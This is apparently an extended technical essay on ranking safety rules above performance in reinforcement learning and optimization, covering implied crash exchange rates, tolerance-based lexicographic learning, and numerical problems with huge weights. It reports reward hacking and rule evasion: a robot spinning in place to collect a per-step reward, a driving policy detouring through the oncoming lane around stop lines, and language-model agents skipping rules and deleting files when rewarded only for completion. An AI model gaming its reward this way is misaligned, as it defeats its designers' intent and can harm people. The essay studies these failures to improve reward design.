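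Because there are finitely many deterministic policies, their probabilities of meeting any one objective have a smallest non-zero difference, p_min. Hahn and colleagues give the lowest objective a weight of 1 and make each higher weight at least 1 + 1/p_min times the one below. This is the place-value rule again, applied to probabilities that range from 0 to 1 in steps of at least p_min. If p_min is 0.01, two objectives need weights of 101 and 1, and three need 10,201, 101 and 1.

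A learning agent cannot observe an endless run, so the method ends runs at random. Each time the agent reports progress on some objectives, the run ends with a small probability 1 − ζ, and if it ends, the agent receives the weights of those objectives as its reward. This can reward progress on an objective that the agent would later have abandoned, which distorts each probability by up to ε. To preserve the priority order, ε times the sum of the weights must be less than p_min. With weights of 101 and 1, ε must be below about 0.0001. Larger weights require a smaller ε, and therefore a ζ closer to 1 and longer runs.

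Their theorem states that, with suitable weights and ζ close enough to 1, an optimal deterministic policy for the single reward is also lexicographically best. This is compatible with Skalse and Abate's impossibility result because the theorem concerns only which policy is best, not how all the others rank.

In the experiments, Hahn and colleagues tuned the weights by hand instead of calculating them from p_min. In all the ranked tasks, each weight was 10 or 20 times the next. One robot on a 4 × 7 grid moved one or two fields at a time, each with probability 0.5. When its patrol task ranked above safety, it completed the patrol with probability 1 and stayed safe with probability 0.75. With the order reversed, it stayed safe with probability 1 and completed the patrol with probability 0.5. The probability of meeting a third objective, reaching a charger, was 0.25 with the first order and 0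 with the second.

Switching from the safe policy to the other one lowers the probability of safety by 0.25, but raises that of the patrol by 0.5 and that of charging by 0.25. With weights of 20 for the patrol and 1 for charging, the weight on safety must exceed (20 × 0.5 + 0.25) / 0.25 = 41 for the safe policy to score higher. The experiment used 400. Moderate weights worked here because the differences in probability were large, unlike those in the chain.

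### Ties in learned estimates

Applying the ranking directly, instead of choosing M, can go wrong in reinforcement learning because the agent doesn't know the transition probabilities and has to estimate expected totals from experience. Suppose two actions both lead to a violation with probability 0.02, and the agent's estimates are 0.0199 and 0.0201. An agent that compares them exactly chooses the first action, even if the second is much better on every lower rule. Hahn and colleagues say they don't optimize their estimated probabilities lexicographically because any noise in the top objective, however small, would outweigh every real difference in the lower ones.

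In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Skalse, Hammond and colleagues handle near-ties with a tolerance τ. For each objective, the agent estimates every action's Q-value, the expected total reward from taking that action and continuing from there. In each state, it finds the best Q-value for the first objective and keeps every action whose Q-value is within τ of it. It then does the same among those actions for the second objective, and so on down the list. When the agent updates its estimates for a lower objective, it considers only the future actions kept under the higher ones.

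Skalse and colleagues prove that this method converges to a lexicographically optimal policy in a finite MDP if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and τ is smaller than the smallest difference between the true Q-values of two actions in a state. Exact ties must be excluded, or no positive τ would qualify. They acknowledge that the designer generally cannot know this limit in advance. The tolerance τ therefore depends on the same kind of unknown gap as M, and a smaller gap requires a smaller τ and a larger M.

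Even if the tolerance τ is too large, the eventual loss on the top objective is at most τ/(1 − γ), because the agent gives up at most τ at each step. With γ = 0.99 and τ = 0.001, this bound is 0.1, which would be large for a collision probability. A similar guarantee holds for the second objective but not for the third or any below it. If the tolerance on the second objective is too large, it can allow an action that is arbitrarily bad for the third. Shrinking τ during training helps only if τ shrinks more slowly than the estimates settle. Otherwise, the agent may permanently exclude one of two tied actions.

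Skalse and colleagues also give a version for policies trained by gradient methods, such as neural networks. The algorithm improves the first objective, then improves the second more slowly while keeping the first within τ of the value it reached. Each such condition has its own multiplier, which grows while the condition fails. Each update still follows a weighted sum of the objectives, but the weights change during training.

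In randomly generated MDPs with 256 or 512 states, learning time grew more slowly than the number of objectives. The researchers then compared their algorithms with three constrained methods, which maximize reward while meeting a target for safety. In a grid with unsafe squares, one lexicographic agent was the safest but earned no reward. Two others were about as safe as the best constrained methods and earned the most reward. At a simulated road intersection, every algorithm had about as many collisions as an agent acting at random, yet the lexicographic agents learned to reach their destination more often. The researchers call this failing gracefully. But it also means an agent can get better at the task without learning the safety objective, and its reward won't show that the top rule has failed.

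### Lexicographic learning since 2025

Even with perfect estimates, strict priority can leave the lower rules with little influence, because two actions rarely carry exactly the same risk. Several later methods increase that influence by adding a tolerance. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) assumes known transition probabilities and solves one objective at a time, keeping the actions within a slack ε of the best. Its top objective is the expected worst cost on a route instead of the total, so the state must also record the worst cost so far.

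*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) applies lexicographic choice to agents that must follow norms. The agent first minimizes the expected number of violations, then its non-compliance with norms it has overridden, and only then maximizes reward. In *LPPG-RL*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) object that earlier lexicographic methods need either hand-tuned thresholds or discrete domains. Their method projects the policy's gradient updates to keep them consistent with the priorities.

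*Efficient Online Lexicographic Generalized Low-Rank Matrix Bandits* (2026) compares a lexicographic method with one that combines the objectives into a single score. It studies bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses an option and learns from the result, and gives upper bounds on regret, the reward lost while learning. In the most favourable case, the factor in the bound that depends on the number of objectives, m, falls from m to √m, or from 9 to 3 with nine objectives. Because these are upper bounds, the actual difference between the two methods could be smaller or larger.

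## How optimizers use a finite exchange rate

With a finite weight, an optimizer breaks the higher rule whenever doing so improves the combined score on the lower rules and the performance objective by more than the added penalty. This happens even when the optimizer works correctly, because it compares only totals. In searching for the lowest total, it also finds violations that lower the total, and a more thorough search finds more of them.

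A hypothetical hospital delivery cart has a higher-priority rule to stay out of marked zones in front of the lifts, with a penalty of 1,000 per metre of intrusion. Travel time costs 1 per second. The cart can therefore trade 1 centimetre of intrusion for 10 seconds of travel time, even though a weight of 1,000 looks like strict priority.

### Where a violation pays

Suppose cutting a corner by 1 centimetre saves the cart 30 seconds because it doesn't have to wait for a bed to pass. The penalty is 10 and the saving is 30, so the cart cuts the corner. It would go up to 3 centimetres into the zone for the same saving. Although the weight is large, the penalty is small because the violation is so small. If the gain keeps growing with the violation, the optimizer doesn't stop at a small violation, which is why the minimum in the earlier two-variable example jumped from (3, 5) to (8, 0).

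Small gains can also add up over time. Suppose the cart chooses a parking spot at the start of its shift, and a spot 5 centimetres inside the zone shortens every delivery round by half a second. If the score penalizes only the deepest intrusion of each shift, the penalty is 50. One round recovers only 0.5 of that, but 200 rounds recover 100, so the cart takes the spot. If the penalty applied on every round, it would outweigh the gain however many rounds the cart made.

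Gains on different rules add up in the same way. A 5-centimetre intrusion might save 15 points of time, 15 of energy, 12 of noise and 10 of jerky movement. The total gain of 52 exceeds the penalty of 50, but a designer who compares the penalty with each gain separately will think it is more than three times as large as necessary. The range-and-resolution bound avoids this mistake by adding the ranges of all the lower rules.

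For a shift of 200 rounds, a weight above 2,000 per metre would keep the cart out of the parking spot. If the shift has no end and the score does not discount later savings, no weight is enough, as with late visits on an open-ended schedule. Even at a million per metre, the savings exceed the penalty after 100,000 rounds.

Rewards that an agent collects at every step often cause this problem. *Nonholonomic Narrow Dead-End Escape with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a car-like robot to get out of dead ends. The robot gains 500 for reaching the exit and loses 100 for a minor collision or 500 for a crash. It also earns a little at each step for its speed and rate of turning, to discourage it from freezing. If it earned 1 point per step for moving, 100 steps would offset a minor collision and 500 steps would equal the reward for getting out. Whether this matters depends on how long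 an episode can last. *Sight Over Site* (2025) describes a robot that did exploit a per-step reward. Instead of inspecting a target as intended, it often rotated in place until time ran out, because it kept collecting a small reward for facing the target. The designers added a penalty for staying near the same position for more than three consecutive steps.

The penalty can also be lower than intended because the violation measure misses part of the harm. Xiao and colleagues scale violations to between 0 and 1, and let the designer combine them over time and over road users by taking a maximum, a sum or an integral. Suppose a car passes three cyclists too closely, with a violation of 0.4 each time. With a weight of 1,000, the sum gives a penalty of 1,200 and the maximum gives 400. Under the maximum, once the car has passed one cyclist too closely, it can do the same to the other two without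 increasing the penalty.

A penalty weight has no effect on violations that the measure misses. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) describes a driving policy trained among copies of itself on a map of Tartu, Estonia. The policy lost points for crossing a stop line at a red light, but each line spanned only the lane entering the junction, so the policy learned to go around it through the oncoming lane. These detours accounted for about 16 percent of the 110 red-light violations inspected on a separate benchmark. Most of the others occurred because the benchmark defined a violation differently from the training reward. Neither a larger weight nor strict priority would have prevented the detours, because the measure recorded them as zero violations.

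### Reading the rate off a reward

Designers seldom state an exchange rate between crashes and completed trips, but their rewards imply one. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, showed how to find it by comparing three outcomes: the car stays parked, it reaches its destination, or it drives well until it crashes halfway. People would rank the successful trip first and the crash last. Let G be the total reward for an outcome and p the probability of success. Driving and staying parked are equally good when

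G(parked) = p G(success) + (1 − p) G(crash).

Solving for the odds of success gives

p / (1 − p) = (G(parked) − G(crash)) / (G(success) − G(parked)).

This is the number of successful trips needed to make up for one crash. Adding half a trip for the distance covered before the crash and multiplying by the length of a trip gives the kilometres per crash at which driving is just worthwhile.

For example, suppose a car earns 1 point per kilometre, a trip is 10 kilometres long and a crash deducts 20 points. A crash halfway scores 5 − 20 = −15, a successful trip scores 10 and staying parked scores 0. One crash therefore cancels the points from 1.5 successful trips, so driving and staying parked score the same on average when the car crashes once every (1.5 + 0.5) × 10 = 20 kilometres. If a crash deducted only 4 points, crashing halfway would score 1, more than staying parked.

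Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and studied ten in detail, nine of which gave enough information for the calculation. In seven of the nine, the crash scored higher than staying parked. The other two ranked the outcomes correctly but still allowed far too many crashes. As a rough lower bound on the driving safety that society accepts, the researchers estimated the crash rate of drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the United States. Even under the strictest of the nine rewards, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as those drivers would have been acceptable.

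These figures are now mainly of historical interest, and one of the nine papers concerned a racing game, where road safety standards do not apply. But they show how little attention designers had paid to the implied rate. All eight teams that told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards had adjusted them by trial and error until the trained policy looked satisfactory.

### Rates in rewards from 2025 and 2026

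The same calculation works for newer reward functions. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives a simulated car 25 points for arriving. It subtracts 10 for hitting another vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian, hitting a cyclist or leaving the road. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) gives 1 point for reaching the goal and subtracts 0.75 for each collision, after which the car can keep driving.

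*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) also gives 1 point for reaching the goal. A collision ends the trip and subtracts a fixed amount plus 0.1 for every metre per second of speed. The fixed amount is 3.0 for the "normal" and "cautious" driving styles and 0.2 for the "aggressive" one. The policy of Sisask and colleagues receives 0.25 for each of up to eight waypoints on a trip. At its strictest setting, a collision at 10 m/s subtracts 2 points and ends the trip.

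The table leaves out discounting and small rewards such as those for speed and lane position, and scores staying put as zero. For Sisask and colleagues, it assumes eight waypoints and a crash after four. The last column gives the crash probability below which setting off scores better than staying put.

| Reward and type of crash | Success | Crash | Successes per crash | Break-even crash risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
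| *Nonholonomic Narrow Dead-End Escape with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, minor collision | 500 | −100 | 0.2 | 83% |
| Same reward, crash | 500 | −500 | 1 | 50% |
| *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving*, vehicle | 25 | −10 | 0.4 | 71% |
| Same reward, pedestrian or cyclist | 25 | −15 | 0.6 | 63% |
| Sisask and colleagues, 10 m/s | 2 | −1 | 0.5 | 67% |
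| Distelzweig and colleagues, aggressive, 10 m/s | 1 | −1.2 | 1.2 | 45% |
| Same reward, normal, 10 m/s | 1 | −4 | 4 | 20% |
| Cornelisse and colleagues, one collision, then the goal | 1 | 0.25 | none | none |

The last row has no break-even risk because a car that collides once and still reaches its goal scores 0.25, more than a car that never moves. If the collision ended the trip, the car would score −0.75 and the break-even risk would be 57 percent. Ending the trip lowers the score for a crash because the car also loses whatever reward it would have earned afterwards. *Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?* (2026) gets a similar effect while letting the robot continue from where it is. The learning update treats a collision as the end of the run, so later rewards cannot offset the penalty.

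The dead-end robot's designers say they set the terminal rewards so that safety clearly dominates. They compare the collision penalties with the small rewards for movement, and the penalties are large by that comparison. But the robot also receives a reward of 500 for getting out, and the penalty for a minor collision is small relative to that.

Even the strictest rate in the table allows crashes far more often than human drivers have them. At 10 m/s, a nine-second scene like those Distelzweig and colleagues use covers 90 metres, so four successes per crash correspond to about 400 metres per crash. Cornelisse and colleagues cite one crash per 24,800 kilometres for human drivers in San Francisco. For the point of indifference to match that human rate on 90-metre trips, the crash penalty would have to be about 276,000 times the reward for reaching the goal.

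A low rate is sometimes deliberate. Distelzweig and colleagues want some of their simulated drivers to be aggressive so that other planners have to handle them. *Heterogeneous Self-Play for Realistic Highway Traffic Simulation* (2026) states that its terms for events such as collisions are soft preferences, not hard constraints.

### What trained agents do with the price

An implied rate shows which trades an agent would accept, but not how often those trades are available. Only about 0.5 percent of the cars that had to drive anywhere in the study by Cornelisse and colleagues collided, although the last row of the table suggests they should crash all the time. In most scenes a collision gains a car nothing, so the size of the penalty hardly matters. The exceptions are cars with distant goals, which have only nine seconds to get there. The researchers found that these cars tried to squeeze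 past others and had more collisions and off-road incidents. The reward makes a collision worthwhile for these cars if the only alternative is to miss the goal, but a tight time limit would also cause more unintentional mistakes.

Sisask and colleagues provide more direct evidence because they varied the penalty weights. Each simulated car could observe its own weights, which were drawn at random between 0 and 1. Cars with a very low penalty for leaving the road left it more often. Above a weight of about 0.25, a higher penalty made no further difference, presumably because the benefit of leaving the road never exceeded the penalty at that weight. Pairs in which both cars had a collision weight below 0.1 made up 1 percent of all pairs but 8 percent of collisions. At least one car had such a low weight in 49 percent of collisions, compared with about 19 percent of all pairs if the weights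 are independent.

*C-STEP* (2026) found the same kind of trade in a simulated maze with a narrow path and a wide one. The agent with a standard navigation reward took the faster, narrow path and collided more often than an agent also rewarded for having room to manoeuvre.

In *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (Hao, 2026), a simulated robot arm has to reach a goal behind two pillars that it cannot see but whose usual positions it can learn. Each step inside a pillar carries a penalty of 0.2. Every step also carries a penalty of 0.05 plus the distance to the goal in metres. At 15 centimetres from the goal, one extra step adds 0.05 + 0.15 = 0.2, the same as the penalty for a step inside a pillar, so even a short detour can be penalized more than going straight through. The arm collided in 6.5 percent of test runs with this pillar penalty and in 1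 percent with one 50 times as large.

Hao then increased the pillars' radius from 30 to 55 millimetres without retraining the arm, and the collision rate at the original penalty rose to about 90 percent. Most of the increase occurred because the arm couldn't see that the pillars had changed, not because it traded collisions for reward. It followed the same paths as before, which had cleared the thinner pillars by less than a centimetre on average. Even with the 50-fold penalty, it reached the goal without a collision in only 18 percent of runs. A reward that also penalized coming within 8 centimetres of a pillar raised this to 89 percent. The collision measure is zero just outside the pillar, so a heavier weight on it gives the arm little reason to keep its distance.

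Many agents receive no penalty for breaking rules that don't affect the result. In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) trained language models on administration and customer-service tasks with rules such as checking a precondition before acting. When the reward depended only on completing the task, the models broke the rules in nearly every episode. On a benchmark of real shell commands, one such model committed 3.71 violations per episode, such as destructive file deletions. Adding a penalty for violations and a reward for compliant actions reduced this to 0.66. The success rate was about 10 percent with the penalty and 12 percent without it, a difference within the random variation between training runs.

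### When doing nothing scores best

A penalty can also be so large that the agent avoids the task. Suppose a driving agent earns 1 point for reaching its goal and loses 100 for crashing. If it crashes on 10 percent of its trips, it scores 0.9 − 10 = −9.1 on average, so it does better by staying put and scoring 0. Driving becomes worthwhile only when the agent crashes on less than 1 trip in 101. A skilled driver may meet that threshold, but a beginner can't, and if it stops driving, it won't get the practice it needs to improve.

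If the reward contains only penalties, doing nothing is the best policy even for a skilled agent. *DriveMind* (2025) tested older driving rewards for comparison and found that one with only a collision penalty led to speeds near zero. Li and Shi call this the inaction trap. When they removed the reward for completing the task and left only the penalty, the success rate fell to zero in every training run. With both parts in place, their model issued about 13 productive commands per episode, up from 4.

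The size of the penalty alone doesn't predict whether an agent will freeze. *DriveMind* describes one reward with a collision weight of 5 that often produced overly cautious driving, and another with a weight of 10 under which the car moved but wandered within its lane. The two rewards measure progress and comfort differently, so their weights aren't comparable. Cornelisse and colleagues warn that agents can freeze even when a collision doesn't end the trip. Early in training, an agent that acts at random hits a road edge far more often than it reaches its goal, so it learns to avoid the actions that preceded the penalties, such as accelerating. The researchers recommend enough random exploration for the agent to reach the goal occasionally.

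Knox and colleagues consider this the main objection to demanding a realistic crash rate from a reward. They respond by separating what the designer wants from what helps the agent learn. The collision weight can start small and rise to its true value as the agent improves, or training can start from a policy that already drives reasonably well. The lenient weights they criticize would then be a temporary training aid rather than a measure of how much a crash matters.

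The opposite can happen if waiting is heavily penalized. In early trials, Hao ended each run at the first collision, and without the proximity penalty the robot arm collided in 100 percent of runs. The reward may have encouraged this, though Hao regards it as a failure to learn. An arm 25 centimetres from the goal loses 0.3 points per step, so it loses 30 points if it stays there for all 100 steps, but only about 1.7 if it hits a pillar on its fifth step. Reaching the goal is better still because it earns a bonus of 5, but an arm that hasn't yet learned how to get there does best by crashing quickly.

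### Should some rules have no price?

One view is that any finite exchange rate between safety and convenience is a mistake. Penlington and colleagues write that avoiding a collision is "incomparably more important" than obeying a traffic rule. A designer who holds this view regards every example in this section as a failure of the method, even when the rate is high.

The other view starts from the small risks people accept for ordinary benefits every time they drive. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing all the effects of driving in money. For deaths, they point to the value of a statistical life, which governments derive from what people will pay for small reductions in risk. The US Department of Transportation's figure for 2020 was $11.6 million. On this view, a good reward should trade real goals against each other, and the error is using the wrong rate.

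A 10-kilometre taxi ride might be worth $10 to the passenger and carry a 1 in 100 million risk of killing someone. If the top rule is to minimize the probability of a fatal collision, the taxi never leaves the kerb, even if the passenger needs to get to hospital. With the department's figure, the risk costs about 12 cents, which is less than the ride is worth, so the taxi sets off. It would stay parked only if the risk exceeded about 1 in 1.2 million. A fleet that made a million such trips a day would kill someone about every 100 days, and a supporter of finite rates has to defend those deaths openly.

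Now suppose the passenger offers $20 million if the taxi runs over a person standing in the road. An optimizer using the finite rate would accept, because the offer exceeds $11.6 million, whereas one using strict priority would refuse. Hardly anyone would defend accepting. The official figure doesn't support it, because that figure describes what people pay to reduce small risks, and a constant weight extends it linearly to certain death.

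Supporters of strict priority can reply that a planner normally scores the path it expects to follow, not every remote possibility. Under this scoring, a moving taxi and a parked one both have a collision violation of zero on an empty road, so the choice depends on the lower rules. The taxi moves only because the measure leaves out the remaining risk. The designer still has to decide how much risk to leave out, and does so without considering the passenger's reasons for travelling.

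The $20 million offer is a problem for the finite rate mainly because the benefit has no upper limit. If the designer caps the value of any trip at $1,000, the taxi never accepts a risk of death above 1 in 11,600, whatever the passenger offers, but it still makes ordinary trips. A finite rate can therefore refuse every serious violation and still accept the tiny risks of driving, provided that the possible gain under the lower rules is capped. This won't satisfy someone who thinks that even a 1 in 100 million risk should have no price, but they would have to explain why the taxi should drive at all.

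Most of the published rates would fail on either view if they were used to control a real car. In the strictest reward in the table, the penalty for a crash equals the reward for four completed trips. If each trip were worth $10, a crash would count as a $40 loss.

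## Numerical trouble from very large weights

Designers naturally raise a penalty that is too small, but on a computer a very large weight can erase differences between plans on the lower rules, slow the search for the best plan or make the solver fail. In theory, the top rule's weight has no upper limit, because if the weights already reproduce strict priority exactly, they still do when only that weight is raised.

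### How many ranked rules fit in one number

Most optimization software stores numbers in double precision, which keeps 53 binary digits, or about 16 decimal digits. It represents every whole number up to 2^53, about 9 × 10^15, exactly. Just above that, it can represent only even numbers, so the computer stores 10^16 + 1 as 10^16. If the top rule adds 10^16 to a plan's score and the lowest rule adds 1, the lowest rule has no effect.

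Whether the smaller number is lost in the sum depends on the ratio between the two numbers, so changing the units of the whole score doesn't help. Gurobi, which makes a widely used commercial solver, gives the example of 10^10 + 10^-7, which comes out as exactly 10^10.

This limits how many ranked rules one score can hold. With place-value weights and 1,000 levels per rule, double precision can hold five rules, which need 10^15 different scores, but not six, which need 10^18. Single precision, which is common in neural network training, keeps 24 binary digits and is exact for whole numbers only up to about 16.8 million. That is enough for two such rules, which need a million scores, but not three. Yes/no rules have only two levels each, so double precision can hold 53 of them.

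The twelve rules in the driving experiments of Halder and colleagues take up 52 binary digits, which is close to the limit of double precision. One more rule with 32 levels would have exceeded it.

Weights that can push the score over the limit do no harm while the top rule is satisfied, because the score is then small. With six rules of 1,000 levels, the top weight is 10^15, and scores stay exact up to level 8 of the top rule. At level 999, neighbouring double-precision numbers are 128 apart, so rounding removes most differences on the lowest rule. The lower rules therefore lose influence when the system cannot avoid a serious violation of the top rule.

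The range-and-resolution bound ignores any violation that every plan shares, because it adds the same amount to every score. But in floating-point arithmetic, that amount still uses up digits. If every plan breaks the top rule by at least 100 units and the weight is 10^14, every score is at least 10^16, and a difference of 1 on a lower rule can be lost to rounding. Subtracting the shared 100 units before multiplying by the weight avoids this.

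Halder and colleagues recommend exact integer arithmetic for larger scores. This removes the limit for a planner that only compares finished plans. It doesn't help a planner that follows slopes, because a score made of whole-number levels has no useful slope. If the designer uses continuous violations instead, the optimizer adds the slopes of all the rules in floating-point arithmetic, and a slope of 1 from the lowest rule disappears next to a slope of 10^16 from the top one, just as the violation did.

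### Condition numbers and slow searches

Large weights can cause trouble long before they exhaust the available numerical precision. The condition number of a problem measures how much a small relative error in its data can grow in the answer. For a quadratic score, it is the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest. A high ratio means the score forms a narrow valley with steep sides and a nearly flat floor.

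A squared penalty produces such a valley. Suppose a plan has two variables, x and y, the performance objective is J = (x − 2)² + y², and a rule requires x + y to be at most 1. In terms of the sum s = x + y and the difference d = x − y, the score beyond the limit is

½(s − 2)² + ½(d − 2)² + w(s − 1)².

The curvature is 1 + 2w in the direction of s and 1 in the direction of d, so the condition number is 1 + 2w. Setting the slopes to zero gives d = 2 and

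s = 1 + 1/(1 + 2w).

The remaining violation is therefore exactly 1 divided by the condition number. In this example, reducing the violation to a tenth makes the condition number ten times larger.

Gradient descent repeatedly subtracts the slope times a step size η from each variable. Each step multiplies the error in s by 1 − η(1 + 2w) and the error in d by 1 − η. If η is 2/(1 + 2w) or more, the error in s stops shrinking, so the steep direction limits the step size. With η = 1/(1 + 2w), s is correct after one step, but each step removes only a fraction 1/(1 + 2w) of the error in d.

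| Weight w | Condition number | Remaining violation | Step size must be below | Steps to cut the error in d to a thousandth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21 | 0.048 | 0.095 | 142 |
| 1,000 | 2,001 | 0.0005 | 0.001 | 13,800 |
| 1,000,000 | about 2 million | 0.0000005 | 0.000001 | 13.8 million |

The result satisfies the rule closely, but performance suffers. Suppose the search starts at x = y = 1 with a weight of a million and stops after 10,000 steps. The violation is negligible, but d has risen only from 0 to 0.01 when it should reach 2, and J is 2.48 instead of 0.5. A designer who checks only for violations would think that the optimizer had succeeded.

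For methods with momentum, which carry over part of the previous step, the number of steps grows with the square root of the condition number. Newton's method uses the curvature as well as the slope and solves this example in one step at any weight. Starting with a small weight and raising it gradually gives gradient descent better starting points, but it doesn't change the condition number of the final problem.

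Newton's method and most solvers for linear programs have to solve systems of equations, and a high condition number makes those solutions less accurate. FICO, which makes the Xpress solver, gives an approximate upper bound on the error in the computed variables of a linear program:

4 × condition number × largest right-hand side / 10^16.

With a condition number of 10^8 and limits of up to 1,000, the bound is 0.00004, or 40 times the solver's default tolerance. The condition number is computed from the constraints that define a corner of the set of plans, so a weight that appears only in the objective doesn't change it. However, FICO notes that large cost coefficients also reduce accuracy.

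### Tolerances multiplied by weights

Because of rounding, a solver has to accept plans that miss a limit slightly. According to Gurobi's *Tolerances and User-Scaling*, the default tolerance is 10^-6 for limits and 10^-5 for whole-number variables. These tolerances are absolute, so they don't scale with the numbers in the problem.

A large weight multiplies such errors. Suppose the hospital cart from the previous section has a penalty of 10^8 points per metre for entering a marked zone, and each second of travel still adds 1 point. An error of 10^-6 metres then changes the total by 100 points, as much as 100 seconds of travel. If rounding makes the fast route appear to enter the zone by 0.6 × 10^-6 metres, the solver can choose a route that takes 59 seconds longer. An error in the other direction can hide a real violation of the same size.

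The weight times the tolerance should therefore be smaller than any difference that matters on the lower rules. If that difference is 1 and the tolerance is 10^-6, the weight must stay below 10^6. Gurobi's *Multiple Objectives* also advises against objective weights above 10^6.

It also advises against weights below 10^-6, so a designer can't solve the problem by dividing all the weights by the largest one. A linear programming solver stops when no change to a variable would improve the score by more than 10^-6 per unit, the default optimality tolerance. If the top rule has weight 1 and travel time has weight 10^-8, saving a second improves the score by only 10^-8, so the solver can stop without trying to shorten the trip.

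With very large weights, the solver may be unable to confirm that any plan is optimal. When it subtracts numbers of around 10^12, rounding alone produces errors of about 10^-4, a hundred times the tolerance. *Numerical considerations*, the guidance for the open-source solver HiGHS, warns that large objective coefficients can require unrealistic accuracy and make the solver fail.

Many small errors can add up to the same effect as one error multiplied by a large weight. *Tolerances and numerical issues*, a tutorial for the modelling language JuMP, minimizes one of 8,192 variables that must be non-negative and add up to 1, subject to 13 further limits. The correct minimum is 0.848. With a tolerance of 10^-4, the solver SCS reported success after 75 iterations with a minimum of 0.00003. No limit was violated by more than 0.00005, but 8,086 variables were slightly negative. A tolerance of 10^-6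 gave the right answer after 400 iterations. According to the tutorial, tighter tolerances take longer, and a solver may not reach them in a reasonable time.

Large constants inside the constraints cause a separate problem. A planner with a yes/no rule often uses a variable y that is 1 if the plan breaks the rule and 0 otherwise, and requires the violation x to be at most y times a large constant M. In Gurobi's example, M is 10^6 and the solver accepts y = 0.0000099999 as zero, which allows x to reach 9.999. If x is in centimetres, the cart can enter the zone by almost 10 centimetres while the solver treats the rule as satisfied. Penalizing y does little to prevent this, since even a weight of 10^6 adds almost 10 points at most.

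If the designer knows that x can't exceed 1,000, lowering M to 1,000 cuts the leak to 0.01. Gurobi also offers constraints that express the condition without an M, but they often take longer to solve. Rounding y to zero afterwards breaks the constraint that links x to y, so it doesn't repair the plan.

### What solver makers recommend

For ranked objectives, Gurobi currently advises making M as small as possible or using its built-in sequential method. It also recommends choosing units so that good plans have objective values below 10^6. JuMP suggests keeping the largest coefficient in any row or column less than 10^6 times the smallest. These rules of thumb allow a much smaller range of weights than double precision does. With 1,000 levels per rule, the third rule from the bottom already has a weight of 10^6, so the practical limit is about three rules instead of five.

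Automatic scaling can't recover much of the numerical range lost to large weights. HiGHS has an option that multiplies all objective coefficients by the same factor, which leaves the ratios between them unchanged. Gurobi's support staff explained in *Numerical and speed issues related to objective coeficients in multiobjective model* that a solver can scale an objective that has only large coefficients, but that a mixture of large and small ones is much harder to scale. Weights that imitate a ranking necessarily create this mixture.

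Exceeding the recommended limit does not always cause trouble. In *Most efficient way to solve multiple objectives*, a post on the same support forum, Fabio described a model with weights of 10^7, 10^4 and 1. The weighted and sequential methods sometimes gave different values for the variable with weight 1. Gurobi's staff replied that such differences are expected, and that large objective weights often work if the rest of the model is well scaled. The differences could also have come from weights too close together, since a ratio of 1,000 is not always enough to enforce strict priority.

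Gurobi demonstrates the effect of poor scaling on a linear program with 2,172 variables. A script rescaled each variable's units by a random factor, which does not change the problem in exact arithmetic.

| Largest factor | Iterations | Result |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1,022 | optimal |
| 10^3 | 1,476 | same optimal value |
| 10^7 | 16,200 | same optimal value, but with a warning that limits were off by up to 839,220 |
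| 10^8 | 488 | "infeasible or unbounded" |

The last run is the most misleading, because it finished quickly and reported that a solvable problem had no optimal solution. However, this test is harsher than using a large penalty weight, which can leave the constraints unchanged. Changing the units of the variables also changes the constraints, and in the last run their coefficients differed by a factor of more than 10^27.

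### Weights of 10^8 that caused no trouble

Hajieghrary and colleagues used linear penalties with calibrated weights of up to 10^8, a hundred times Gurobi's recommended maximum, and saw no unusual solver behaviour. IPOPT, their open-source solver, needed about the same median number of iterations with these weights as with the much smaller standard weights, and no solve failed with either set. Sequential solving was less reliable in the episode they sampled at every step, where one of its stages failed at 6 of 150 steps.

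The shape of the penalty probably explains much of this. A linear penalty has no curvature on either side of its kink, so a larger weight doesn't increase the curvature as it does with a squared penalty. The planner also removes the kink by giving each violation its own variable, which must be at least as large as the violation and at least zero. The weight then appears only in the objective, where it multiplies this variable. A squared term with a coefficient of 10^-6 adds a little curvature for these variables and improves the conditioning.

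The solver also matters. IPOPT uses curvature, so it can cross a flat valley floor without taking millions of small steps. The group's July planner also takes curvature into account, because it solves a series of quadratic approximations, and it was fast even with squared penalties and weights of up to 10^8.

Even with a linear penalty, plain gradient descent can need far more steps as the weight grows. In the earlier example, each unit of excess speed improves performance by p = 6. With a fixed step size η, the search approaches the limit at 6η per step and, after crossing it, jumps back by (w − 6)η. To keep that jump below 0.001, a search that starts one unit from the limit needs about 9,000 steps at w = 60 and about a million at w = 6,000.

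The planner of Halder and colleagues samples many trajectories and averages them, without using slopes or curvature. Each trajectory's share of the average is proportional to e^(−(S − S_min)/λ), where S is its score, S_min is the lowest score in the sample and λ is a setting that shrinks during the search. The method also includes a correction for the control inputs, which fades as the search proceeds. In the blocked-lane scene, with λ = 1, the second-best plan gets 37 percent of the best plan's share and waiting gets 0.00003 percent. The collision's share is so close to zero that making its weight a million times larger would change almost nothing.

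The result for IPOPT is encouraging but narrow. Only five of the eleven calibrated classes had weights above 800, so a median over all classes may be weak evidence about the largest weights. The weights of the three tiers also differed by a factor of at most about 1,500. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about a long ranking in which each weight is a thousand times the next.

### Rare, huge penalties in training

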